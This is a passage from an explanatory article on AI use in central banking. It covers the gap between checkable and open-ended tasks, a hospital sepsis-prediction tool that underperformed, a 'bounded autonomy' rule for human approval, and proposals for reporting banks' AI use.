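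They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether AI agents could carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. Writing scientific papers is very different from supervising banks, and the result may change when they repeat the tests with better models, as they plan to do. But the distinction matters for central banks. A computer can check whether a bank's report adds up, but even years later nobody can check in the same way whether a rescue was necessary, because nobody knows what would have happened without it.

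AI tools can fail in practice even at tasks whose results can be checked. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, describes a tool made by the health software company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. The essay cites such failures as a major reason AI spreads slowly where safety is at stake.

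Between these positions, Gong considers "bounded autonomy" the most likely near-term outcome, with AI agents working under supervision and within set limits. Sisodia proposes a rule for setting those limits, under which AI may act alone only if a mistake would be minor or easy to reverse and somebody can verify the result independently. If the stakes are high but verification is strong, AI may prepare the decision and a person must approve it. If the stakes are high and verification is weak, people should decide and AI should only help them find and organize information.

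Much of what Danielsson and Uthemann ask for would pass even this strict test, because it delegates no decisions to AI. They want each financial firm to report which AI it uses for each critical function, who supplied it and what data it was trained on. They consider cash management especially important, since if one bank withdraws, similar AI at other banks could lead them to withdraw too. An authority could start collecting that information now. It could also calculate every day whether a proposed lending trigger would have gone off, without lending anything, and publish the results. After a few years it would know how often the trigger gave false alarms, though perhaps not how it would perform in a crisis.
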